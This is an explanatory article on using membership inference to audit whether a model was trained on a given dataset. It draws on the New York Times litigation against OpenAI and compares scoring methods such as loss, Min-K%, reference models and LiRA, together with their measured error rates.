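# Membership inference as a test of whether a model was trained on a given dataset

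## What a training-data audit asks

Membership inference means deciding, from the behaviour of a machine-learning model, whether a particular record was in its training data. A record can be a photograph, a patient's file, a song or a news article. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Computer scientists first studied membership inference as a threat to privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's file was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. Owners of data have since used the same methods for training-data audits, which test whether a company built a model on their material without asking.

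In an audit, a data owner claims that a developer trained a model on their data. The developer usually keeps its training data secret. The owner has to convince a third party, most often a judge, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) calls the evidence the owner must produce a "training data proof". The standard is much higher than it would be for an owner who was only curious, because a judge has to ask how often the same method would accuse a developer who never used the data.

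### A news archive and a language model

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that its articles were used to train the language models behind ChatGPT. (A language model is a program trained on enormous collections of writing to predict how a text continues.) Other publishers joined the litigation, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Center for Investigative Reporting (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). By September 2026 the publishers were asserting rights in more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. According to OpenAI's brief, the publishers' own experts place 6.3 million of these works in the training data. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million or so.

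An expert who can search the training data can test membership by matching text. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles where 80% of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts also share a run of sixteen words. Getting access to the data was harder. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe a "sandbox" in a single room in San Francisco, where their experts worked on laptops that OpenAI supplied. They report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say OpenAI engineers later erased the programs and search results on one of the laptops. They also allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content while it was telling the court that it had no efficient way to do so. These are one side's allegations, but nobody disputes that the inspection took a federal lawsuit and a court order.

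Few owners will get inside access to a model through a lawsuit, though many are trying. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them over training. A photographer or small archive without such a suit can only query the model from outside, and membership inference is a way to get evidence from those queries.

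### Four claims

An owner in a dispute like this makes four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. A record was a member: this article was in the training data.
2. The developer used the dataset: the archive, or some part of it, went into training.
3. The claimant owns the material.
4. The use was unlawful.

A membership test can provide evidence about whether a model was trained on a particular record and whether the developer used a given dataset, but not about who owns the data or whether using it was legal.

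Whether a model was trained on a particular item and whether its developer used the dataset containing that item are separate questions. *AudioTrace* (2026), a method for sound recordings, separates evidence about a collection from the question of whether one owner's audio was used in training. A musician with one song in a large catalogue learns little from proof that the developer used the catalogue if the developer may have taken only a tenth of it. Conversely, an article can be a member even if the developer never used the newspaper's archive, because another site had reposted it. Testing articles individually also allows more errors. If the 4.5 million contested articles were all non-members, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members would still flag about 45,000 of them. A test of the whole archive gives a single answer, so it can be wrong only once.

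In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Querying a model cannot settle this dispute, because the model's output on an article is the same whoever holds the copyright.

Most of the argument in the New York case is about whether the training was lawful. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes training on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public index of billions of webpages, and acknowledges that some of those pages contained news articles. It argues that any such use was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times replies that the companies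 copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. Even a perfect membership test would not affect either argument. Courts have ruled both ways on fair use. Lemley and Cooper cite two California rulings of 2025 that accepted the defence for training language models, and a Delaware ruling that refused it to a company building a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' headnotes. The New York judge had not yet ruled when Rijo (2026) reported on the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

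Two related questions, whether the model repeats the text and whether the model is itself a copy of the work, also need other evidence. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works. That figure matters for the market-harm argument, but it is weak evidence about training, because a model can train on an article and never reproduce it. Membership also does not make the model a copy of the work. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only where the work is straightforward to extract, which is a far more demanding condition than membership.

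The other question is whether the developer copied the data but did not train on it. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained a corpus of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. OpenAI says that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on that corpus. A membership test might help to check this denial. But copying might be a wrong even without training, and a test could not detect it because it would leave no trace in the model.

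### Why training leaves a trace

During training, the developer's software runs a record through the model, measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. A language model has a low loss on a text when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. After many adjustments, the loss tends to be lower on the training records than on similar records that the developer left out, and membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a record was in the training data.

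The gap is widest in a model that overfits, meaning one that performs better on its training records than on fresh records from the same source. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) names overfitting as a common cause of the trace, but not the only one. For a single record in a very large training set, the gap may be tiny. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models that make predictions from tables, the trace depended less on the model's size than on whether the developer had trained it on real tables. Models trained on fixed synthetic data were largely resistant, unless the number of distinct training datasets was extremely low.

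A low loss on a text proves little by itself, because a model also has a low loss on clichés and boilerplate that it never trained on. A model's knowledge of a fact doesn't show that it trained on a particular article either. For example, OpenAI's brief mentions Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic, which a model could have learned from many different pages. Shokri and colleagues make this distinction for privacy, counting only what a model reveals about a member of the training set beyond what it reveals about an arbitrary member of the same population. An audit needs that comparison too, and most of the difficulty is in finding a fair one.

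### What the auditor can see

How much of the trace an auditor can measure depends on access. With the least access, the auditor sees only the model's final answer, such as the label "cat" from an image classifier or a piece of text from a chatbot. With more access, the auditor also sees probabilities. Shokri and colleagues worked with classifiers that return a probability for every possible class, while a language model can return a probability for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The auditor can compute the loss directly from these probabilities. Both settings are called "black-box" because the auditor sends queries and reads outputs without seeing the model's internals.

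The audit in *idSCD* (2026) requires "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's weights. Even with the weights, the paper presents its results as statistical evidence that should not be taken as definitive proof of use, especially in legal settings. Developers who publish their weights give everyone this access. Otherwise, getting it may require going to court. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) reserves its white-box method for cases in which both sides open their models before a neutral arbitrator, and offers another method that needs only the model's predicted labels.

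Litigation can also give an auditor intermediate access. The publishers' experts in the New York case ran their experiments on verbatim reproduction with non-public GPT models and configurations that the consumer version of ChatGPT does not offer. The public could not have run those experiments, so a method that depends on token probabilities may be unusable on the product that worries the owner.

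### The language of the test

The auditor uses the model's output on a record to compute a membership score, which is meant to be higher if the record was in the training data. The simplest score is the negative loss. The auditor then tests the null hypothesis that the developer did not train the model on the data in question, and rejects it if the score would be very unusual under that hypothesis.

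That "if" needs a definition, because the auditor has one model and wants to know how a different one would have behaved. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has already collected the owner's data along with everything else, and who then flips a coin. On heads the developer deletes the owner's data and trains on the rest; on tails the developer trains on all of it. The null hypothesis describes the heads world. With a threshold for the score fixed in advance, two probabilities characterise the test:

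- False positive rate (FPR) = Pr(score above threshold, given training without the data)
- True positive rate (TPR), or power = Pr(score above threshold, given training with the data)

Raising the threshold lowers both, so an auditor buys protection for innocent developers by missing more guilty ones.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a newspaper holds 1,000 unpublished articles that the developer cannot have had, and 20 of them score at least as high as the disputed article, the p-value is about 0.02. This assumes that the unpublished articles score as the disputed one would have if the model had not been trained on it, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues think owners of ordinary published data cannot justify. An auditor who accuses only when the p-value is 0.01 or less has a false positive rate of at most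 1%. People very often misread a p-value of 0.01 as meaning that the developer is 99% likely to be guilty.

Research papers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The study of tabular models reports a near-perfect AUC on one model, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, after combining many individually weak signals. Middling values are harder to interpret because the AUC averages over all thresholds, while an accusation requires a strict one. For example, if the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.80 identifies only about 3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

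### Nine false accusations in fourteen

A low FPR does not guarantee that most accusations are right. Take 1,000 models, 100 of whose developers used a certain dataset, and a test with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 5%. On average it gives these results:

| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the data | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Did not use the data | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

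Nine of the fourteen accusations are false. The expected share of wrong accusations among all accusations is the false discovery rate (FDR), here about 64%. Shokri and colleagues judge their attack partly by its precision, the share of records flagged as members that really are members, which is the same quantity seen from the other side: a precision of 36% here. If π is the share of developers who used the data, then roughly

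FDR = (1 − π) × FPR / [(1 − π) × FPR + π × TPR]

For a given π, the FDR depends only on the ratio of FPR to TPR. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% or raising the TPR to 50%, with the other rate unchanged, would lower the FDR to about 15%. The prior share π matters just as much. If 900 of the 1,000 developers had used the data, the same weak test would produce 45 correct accusations and one false one.

A judge with a single defendant has no population of 1,000 models to count, so the judge has to estimate the prior probability π from the other evidence. π is much higher for an owner whose pages are in Common Crawl than for the owner of a password-protected database, even if their audits return identical p-values. An auditor who reports only the FPR leaves the third party to estimate π and the true positive rate, while reporting only the precision leaves out the value of π the auditor assumed.

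### From attack to ownership test

Shokri and colleagues studied an attacker who holds a record, can query a model, and wants to learn whether the record was in the model's training data. The attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker chose their training data, the attacker knows which records are members of each, and can train a further model to tell outputs on members from outputs on non-members. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively. On hospital discharge records from Texas it exceeded 70%, which is troubling for patients.

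Maini, Yaghini and Papernot used the same observation to detect stolen models. A rival might copy a company's model by, for example, querying it many times and training on the answers. The researchers reasoned that every stolen copy carries information from the original training data. The owner has that data and can therefore run the membership test, combining weak signals from many records. They proved that, in a simple linear model, the accuracy of a test on one record falls toward chance as the training set grows, but the accuracy of a test on the whole set does not. On standard image collections, they report more than 99% confidence in detecting theft after revealing as few as 50 training records.

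"Dataset Inference: Ownership Resolution in Machine Learning" (2021) introduced a test of whether a whole collection went into training. Its definition already suits a legal audit, since the owner must keep the false positive rate below a stated level or return an inconclusive result. Extending the test from stolen classifiers to language models trained on much of the web is a larger step than it may look, because the paper assumes a private dataset and a newspaper's articles are public.

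### Data as it stands, or data with marks

The audits discussed so far are passive, meaning that the owner tests for data exactly as it was when the developer collected it. An owner can instead make a small change to the data before release, called a mark, and later test the model for the mark to detect whether the data was used in training. *VICTOR* (2025), a method for video collections, distinguishes these two approaches and uses marks, arguing that passive audits have low accuracy and poor robustness. *RepoMark* (2025), which audits the use of code repositories, objects that passive audits can't guarantee their error rates in practice. A researcher in the laboratory knows which records are members and can set the threshold accordingly, but a real auditor doesn't have those labels.

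Marks allow a fair comparison because the owner controls them. If a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues, it can compare the number it used with all those it could have chosen but did not. However, marking can alter the data and create security risks. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts protection methods by how heavily they alter the data, from no change to alterations aggressive enough to prevent unauthorised use. Some of the lighter marks plant a hidden trigger in any model trained on the data, and an outsider who discovers the trigger could use it to manipulate the model's predictions.

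The greater limit is that a mark helps only with text the owner has yet to release. According to OpenAI's brief, as PPC Land reports it, more than 95% of the Times articles at issue appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. The Times could mark future articles, but for its archive it has to rely on a passive audit, on getting the model to reproduce long passages, or on inspecting the training data in the San Francisco room.

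## Membership scores and how they are computed

A membership score reduces a model's output on one record to a single number. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes every membership test as three choices: which signal to take from the model, what extra knowledge to use (more data, or other models), and how to set the threshold. The signal is usually the loss or a closely related quantity. The methods differ more in how they correct for some records being easier to predict than others, and the better corrections require far more computation.

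### Loss and perplexity

Take a text of T tokens, and let p_t be the probability that the model gives to token t after the tokens before it. With ln for the natural logarithm and Σ for a sum over all the tokens:

- Loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p_t
- Perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity increases with the loss, so both rank texts in the same order and an auditor needs only one of them. Training on a text lowers both, so the membership score is the negative of either one.

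The auditor needs the probability of every token in the text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, note that a single pass through the model yields these probabilities without generating any text, so it takes very little compute. The auditor can use a service that returns probabilities for the tokens in a submitted text, or run a copy of the model locally.

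Here is the calculation for "It was raining in Lisbon." as six tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | ln p |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| was | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| raining | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| in | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Lisbon | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| . | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The logarithms add up to −9.03. The loss is 9.03 / 6 = 1.50, and the perplexity is exp(1.50), or about 4.5.

### The least likely tokens

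Most tokens in that sentence carry little information about membership. Almost any English model gives a high probability to "in" after "raining", whether or not it trained on the sentence. Min-K% therefore uses only the least likely tokens:

- Min-K% = the mean of ln p_t over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

With K = 33, the example keeps two tokens, "Lisbon" and "raining", and the score is (−3.91 − 2.30) / 2 = −3.11. A higher score, closer to zero, is stronger evidence of membership.

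Suppose that training on the sentence had doubled the probabilities of those two tokens, to 0.04 and 0.20, and left the others unchanged. The loss would fall by 0.23, from 1.50 to 1.27. Min-K% would rise by 0.69, three times as much, because it averages only the two changed tokens, while the loss averages all six. This advantage depends on training mainly affecting unlikely tokens. If training had raised only the probability of "was", Min-K% would not have changed.

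Min-K% needs the same model access and compute as the loss. The choice of K seems to matter little. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tried values from 5 to 50 on a language model, and tuning K on half of their documents changed the AUC on the other half by less than 0.001.

### Easy texts and hard texts

Boilerplate that the model never trained on can look like a member under all of these scores. Take two texts with invented losses:

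| Text | Loss if unseen | Loss after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lease clause | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Poem in dialect | 4.0 | 3.7 |

An auditor who flags every text with a loss below 2.5 will flag the lease clause and clear the poem, whether or not the developer trained on them. If neither text was in the training data, flagging the lease clause falsely accuses the developer. Clearing the poem is correct, but the auditor would have cleared it even if the developer had trained on it. Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold high enough to catch the poem after training also catches the unseen lease clause. The two texts' losses differ by 2.8 before training, and training changes either loss by at most 0.3.

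A single threshold also makes the false positive rate misleading. If the auditor sets the threshold so that only 1% of unseen poems fall below it, nearly every unseen lease clause will still fall below it. Chen and colleagues call this problem "sample hardness".

One cheap correction uses a file compressor. Zlib, a common compression program, shortens repetitive text a great deal and varied text much less, so the compressed length is a rough measure of how much there was to predict:

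- Zlib ratio = Σ ln p_t / (length of the text in bytes after zlib compression)

Suppose a line that repeats "ha ha" fifty times has a total log-probability of −40 and compresses to 20 bytes, for a ratio of −2. A news paragraph with a total of −400 that compresses to 400 bytes has a ratio of −1, so it ranks as more likely to be a member, although its loss per token is much higher. But zlib only finds strings that recur within the text. The lease clause repeats nothing, so it hardly compresses, and the ratio doesn't correct for the thousands of similar leases that made the clause easy for the model to predict.

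Another correction uses the model's own uncertainty. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Let μ_t be the average of the log-probability over that distribution, and σ_t its standard deviation:

- Surprise score = the mean of (ln p_t − μ_t) over all tokens
- Min-K%++ = the mean of the K% lowest values of (ln p_t − μ_t) / σ_t

If the model spreads its probability evenly over fifty cities, 0.02 each, the log-probability of "Lisbon" equals the model's average μ_t, so ln p_t − μ_t is zero. If it instead puts 0.98 on "London" and 0.02 on "Lisbon", the difference is about −3.8, even though the plain log-probability of "Lisbon" is the same. These scores need the full distribution at every position, not just the probability of the actual token.

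Other methods change the text instead. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, lists one that compares a text's loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. A member should have a lower loss than its altered versions, while an unseen text that is easy to predict should have about the same loss as its altered versions. Each altered version requires another pass through the model.

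### Reference models

The most direct way to find out how hard a text is for a model that has not trained on it is to run the text through such a model. In the coin-flip picture of the null hypothesis, this reference model stands in for the one the developer would have trained after deleting the record. The simplest score subtracts one mean log-probability from the other:

- Reference ratio = mean of ln p_t under the target model − mean of ln p_t under the reference model

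An unseen lease clause scores about 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and a poem in the training data scores 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3, so one threshold can now separate them. The lease clause would score only 0.1 even if it were in the training data, because the correction removes the effect of the text's difficulty but does not enlarge the trace left by training.

Banaei and colleagues also propose a standardised version, which divides the reference ratio by its standard error. This accounts for the number of tokens, since a difference of 0.1 averaged over 5,000 tokens is better evidence than the same difference averaged over 50. The standard error uses an effective number of tokens, somewhat lower than the actual number, because differences at neighbouring tokens are correlated.

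A single reference model gives one estimate of the loss without training on the text, but it does not show how much that loss varies from one training run to the next. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, estimates the variation as well. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor collects a pool of records similar to the developer's data, including the disputed record x.
2. The auditor trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of the models have x in their training data.
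3. The auditor computes the loss on x under every reference model, and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with x and another to those trained without it.
4. The auditor computes the target model's loss on x and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

In symbols:

- LiRA score = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose the target model's loss on x is 2.1. Models trained with x have a mean loss of 2.0 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and models trained without x have a mean loss of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The height of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s at v is exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)).

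- With x: the loss is 0.5 deviations above the mean, and the height is 1.995 × exp(−0.125) = 1.76
- Without x: the loss is 1.67 deviations below the mean, and the height is 1.330 × exp(−1.389) = 0.33

The ratio is 1.76 / 0.33, so a loss of 2.1 is about 5.3 times as likely if the developer trained on x as if it did not. The ratio multiplies the prior odds, so an auditor who had put the chance of membership at 1% should now put it at about 5%.

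The same loss on an easier text can be almost no evidence either way. If models trained without that text had a mean loss of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the "with" curve stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.88, which is slight evidence against membership.

Training models that include x takes a lot of compute when the auditor has many records to test. The "offline" version of LiRA uses only models trained without x, and measures how far the target's loss falls into the lower tail of the "without" curve. In the example, 4.8% of that curve lies at or below 2.1. Banaei and colleagues point out that offline LiRA ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does if the auditor has a single reference model and assumes the same spread for every text.

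LiRA depends on both curves being accurate. In the worked example, a loss of 0.5 would give a ratio of 0.04, strong evidence of non-membership, even though that loss is far lower than even members usually get. This happens because the "without" curve is wider and therefore higher at that distance, but a few dozen reference models cannot show whether the real distributions behave that way. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on fine-tuned copies of a small language model. Its smallest pools of reference models had too few trained with the data to run LiRA at all, and in the next smallest LiRA was less accurate.

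RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, makes do with fewer reference models by also using other records. Let f(x) be a statistic that training raises, such as the model's confidence on x:

- α(x) = f(x) under the target model / average of f(x) over the reference models
- RMIA score = the share of comparison records z for which α(x) / α(z) is at least γ

Here γ is a cut-off that the auditor chooses, for example 1. If the target's confidence on x is 0.30 and the reference models average 0.20, α(x) is 1.5. If 9,700 of 10,000 comparison records have an α of 1.5 or less, x scores 0.97. The score can only change in steps of one divided by the number of comparison records, so an auditor who wants a false positive rate of one in a million needs about a million comparison records.

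*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compared LiRA and RMIA on a language model with 140 million weights. RMIA had the higher AUC with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%.

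*Excess Separability* describes calibration against a set of reference models as unavailable for language models at pre-training scale, which is why much of the work on them uses cheaper scores. The main obstacle is cost, which is serious for an auditor such as a newspaper or a photographer. The auditor also needs data resembling the developer's and some idea of the model's architecture and training recipe.

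### Image classifiers

An image classifier returns a probability for each class. If the auditor doesn't know the correct class, or doesn't trust the label, the entropy of those probabilities can replace the loss:

- H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i, summed over the classes

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. Models tend to be more confident on their training images, so low entropy suggests membership. But entropy is also low when the model is confident in a wrong answer. A variant called modified entropy uses the correct label to distinguish the two cases.

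One image gives one noisy number. To steady it, the auditor makes m slightly altered copies of the image, by shifting it a few pixels, flipping it or adding faint noise, and averages:

- Averaged-entropy score = −(1/m) × Σ H(output on copy j), summed over the m copies

Slightly changed copies of an image also add information that the original alone cannot give. Chen and colleagues describe a method called Merlin, which assumes that training images sit near low points of the loss. Small changes to a member should therefore usually raise the loss, while small changes to a non-member should raise it about as often as they lower it. Data owners can also use membership scores on data they have marked. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) describes an audit that compares the model's score on a published copy of an item with its score on a copy the owner withheld.

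The formula above fails when the classifier returns only a label, because a bare label amounts to a probability of 1 on one class. Its entropy is zero, so every copy of every image gets the same score. The auditor has to average the labels across copies before taking the entropy. If 15 of 16 copies are labeled "heron" and one "stork", the shares are 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.23. If the labels split 10, 4 and 2 among three birds, the entropy is 0.90, and that image is less likely to be a member. This score takes only a few possible values when m is small, so auditors need many copies, and therefore many queries, to separate images that the model classifies consistently. An easy image will still look like a member even if the model was not trained on it.

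### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in steps. During training, the developer's software adds random noise to an image and adjusts the network to predict that noise. The membership score repeats the operation on the disputed image x and measures how well the network recovers it. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, compute it like this:

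1. Pick a noise level t and mix the image with random noise ε: x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε. The number a_t is near 1 for a little noise and near 0 for almost pure noise.
2. Run the network on x_t to get its estimate of the noise, ε̂.
3. Solve for the image: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × ε̂) / √a_t.
4. Take the mean squared difference between x and x̂ over all pixels and colour channels. This is the reconstruction error, e_t.

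Substituting step 1 into step 3 shows that e_t equals the mean squared error in the predicted noise times (1 − a_t) / a_t. That factor is 0.11 when a_t is 0.9 and 9 when a_t is 0.1. A plain average over noise levels would therefore mostly reflect the noisiest ones, where the network can recover little of any image. Jiang and colleagues draw 50 noise levels at random and take the 25th percentile of the errors, because members stand out more at the levels where reconstruction works well. A lower percentile value suggests membership.

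Reconstruction error also depends on how difficult an image is, so a plain blue sky has a low error whether or not the developer trained on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore adapt the threshold to each image. Instead of training another diffusion model, they train a much smaller network on images outside the training data to predict an image's typical error and its spread. For a false positive rate of 1%, they flag an image only if its error, on a logarithmic scale, is at least 2.33 standard deviations below that prediction. They hold that a low error on one image cannot support a claim about a model, so they combine the evidence from a whole private set. They aim to prove model theft rather than the use of data.

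The auditor has to feed a noised image into the network at a chosen step and read its output. This is possible in the setting of Jiang and colleagues, where the verifier has the weights, but not through a public service that only generates images from prompts.

### How well scores identify a single record

Several early papers on large language models reported AUCs of about 0.8, according to Hayes and colleagues, but their test sets used a model's training cutoff to decide which texts were members. One of these sets, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier that counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the articles labelled as members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack on that set. Much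 of what those attacks measured was therefore the date of the articles.

Wang and colleagues built a cleaner comparison from Pythia, a family of models whose developers published their training data, its order, and copies of each model saved during training. They took a copy saved partway through training and counted the text it had already been trained on as members and the text still to come as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data beforehand, the two groups should not differ in any other way. Consistent with this, the word-counting classifier scored 0.505. The researchers then ran six attacks, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. On the largest model, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% was between 0.6% and 1.6%, compared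 with the 1% expected from guessing.

None of those six attacks trains reference models, so their poor results could have come from weak scores rather than from training data leaving no trace. Hayes and colleagues had tested this in 2025 by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights and running LiRA with 128 reference models per target. LiRA beat chance at every size. But for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, its AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model of 85 million weights and was 0.553 for the largest. LiRA did better when models trained on the same text repeatedly, with an AUC of 0.797 for a 140-million-weight model after ten passes.

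They also found that, in an experiment where half of all records were members, only 713 of the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores were members. Accusations based on those scores would therefore have been false more than one time in four. For many records, the verdict also depended on chance, and changing the random order of the training data could flip it from "member" to "non-member".

Banaei and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment on a real developer's recipe. OLMo 2 is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and the exact order of a late training stage of 50 billion tokens. The researchers re-ran that stage for the version with 1 billion weights. They first arranged 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin for each pair. One document went into the training data and the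 other stayed out. The institute's own run, which had the same data everywhere else, served as an almost perfect reference model. For the 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it trained on at most once, the results were:

| Score | Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Zlib ratio | None | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 | 1.3% |
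| Min-K%++ | None | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Surprise score | None | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Reference ratio | Public copy from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Reference ratio | Same recipe, different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Reference ratio | The institute's own run | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Standardised ratio | The institute's own run | 0.778 | 8.8% |

Training on a document raised its log-probability by 0.022 per token on average, and the trained document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But when trained and untrained documents were equally difficult, scores computed without a reference model could barely tell them apart. A reference model recovered much of the signal if it was close to the target. The public copy, which any auditor could download, helped only a little. The model trained on the same recipe did nearly as well as the institute's run, but it also used the developer's exact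 data mixture, which an outsider would have to guess.

Even with the best reference, the test missed over 90% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, using one threshold for all documents. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99 of every 100 documents that the reference ratio flagged would be non-members. One reason is that the extra training data changed each document's score by a different amount, even for documents that were not in that data. Papers from the arXiv preprint server that were kept out of training still gained 0.042 per token, because the run had included many papers like them. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. With the institute's run as reference, a test that pooled the evidence from 13 matched pairs would detect use of the dataset 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate.

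Some single records are much easier to identify as training data. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange reached an AUC of 0.962, against 0.718 for arXiv papers. The average gain from training was almost the same for both, but the posts' scores varied less. With a threshold set on unseen posts from the same site, the reference ratio identified 52% of the posts used in training at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.5% of the papers. Papers were also easier to identify when they were repeated in the training data. The test identified 6% of those that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four appearances and 79% at eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since each rests on about 100 pairs, but an owner whose text many websites have reposted is in a much better position than one whose text appeared once.

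Other evaluations from 2026 report higher AUCs for simple scores. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, from the zlib ratio, one of the simplest scores. For the 1-billion-weight model at the late stage that Banaei and colleagues studied, zlib scored 0.67, compared with 0.517 in Banaei and colleagues' evaluation. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date, and a word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on their data. But they did not match on difficulty, which the zlib ratio only partly corrects for. Their late-stage set also includes curated mathematics problems, which were considerably easier to detect than other kinds of text. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. The lower figures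 are the safer guide for ordinary prose, since the coin flips behind them rule out more alternative explanations.

Combining several scores also improves detection. Niu and colleagues tested arXiv papers on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, where perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.534 and caught 4.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. They split each paper into eight pieces, fitted a regression that weighed several scores for each piece, and combined the results so that a few pieces that looked strongly like training data could decide the outcome. The AUC rose to 0.755 and the share of members caught to 15.6%. But the regression needs documents whose membership the auditor already knows, and a developer in a dispute has little reason to supply them. It can also learn differences between member and non-member papers that have nothing to do with training. Wang and colleagues warn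 that removing duplicates from the training half of Pythia's data, but not from the held-out half, creates such differences. Niu and colleagues caught 53% of members at the same false positive rate on medical records they had used for fine-tuning, though they had trained the model on those records twice.

Access and cost decide which of these scores an auditor can use:

| Score | Access to the target model | Cost |
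|---|---|---|
| Loss, perplexity | Probability of each token | One pass per text |
| Zlib ratio | Probability of each token | One pass per text, plus compressing it |
| Min-K% | Probability of each token | One pass per text |
| Min-K%++, surprise score | Probability of every possible token at each position | One pass per text |
| Reference ratio | Probability of each token | One pass through each of two models, plus training the reference if no suitable one exists |
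| LiRA | Loss on the record | Tens to hundreds of reference models |
| RMIA | Loss or confidence on the record | As few as one or two reference models, plus a large set of comparison records |
| Averaged entropy | Probability of every class | One query per altered copy |
| Averaged entropy, labels only | Predicted label | One query per altered copy, with many more copies |
| Reconstruction error | Weights, or a way to feed in noised images at a chosen step | About 50 passes per image |

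## What the false positive rate is measured over

Banaei and colleagues could calculate a false positive rate for each score on OLMo 2 because they had decided by coin flip which documents went into the training data. A data owner who suspects that a commercial model was trained on their data has no list of members and non-members. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for ordinary published data, such an owner cannot show that any membership score has a low false positive rate, however good future scores become.

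### The argument

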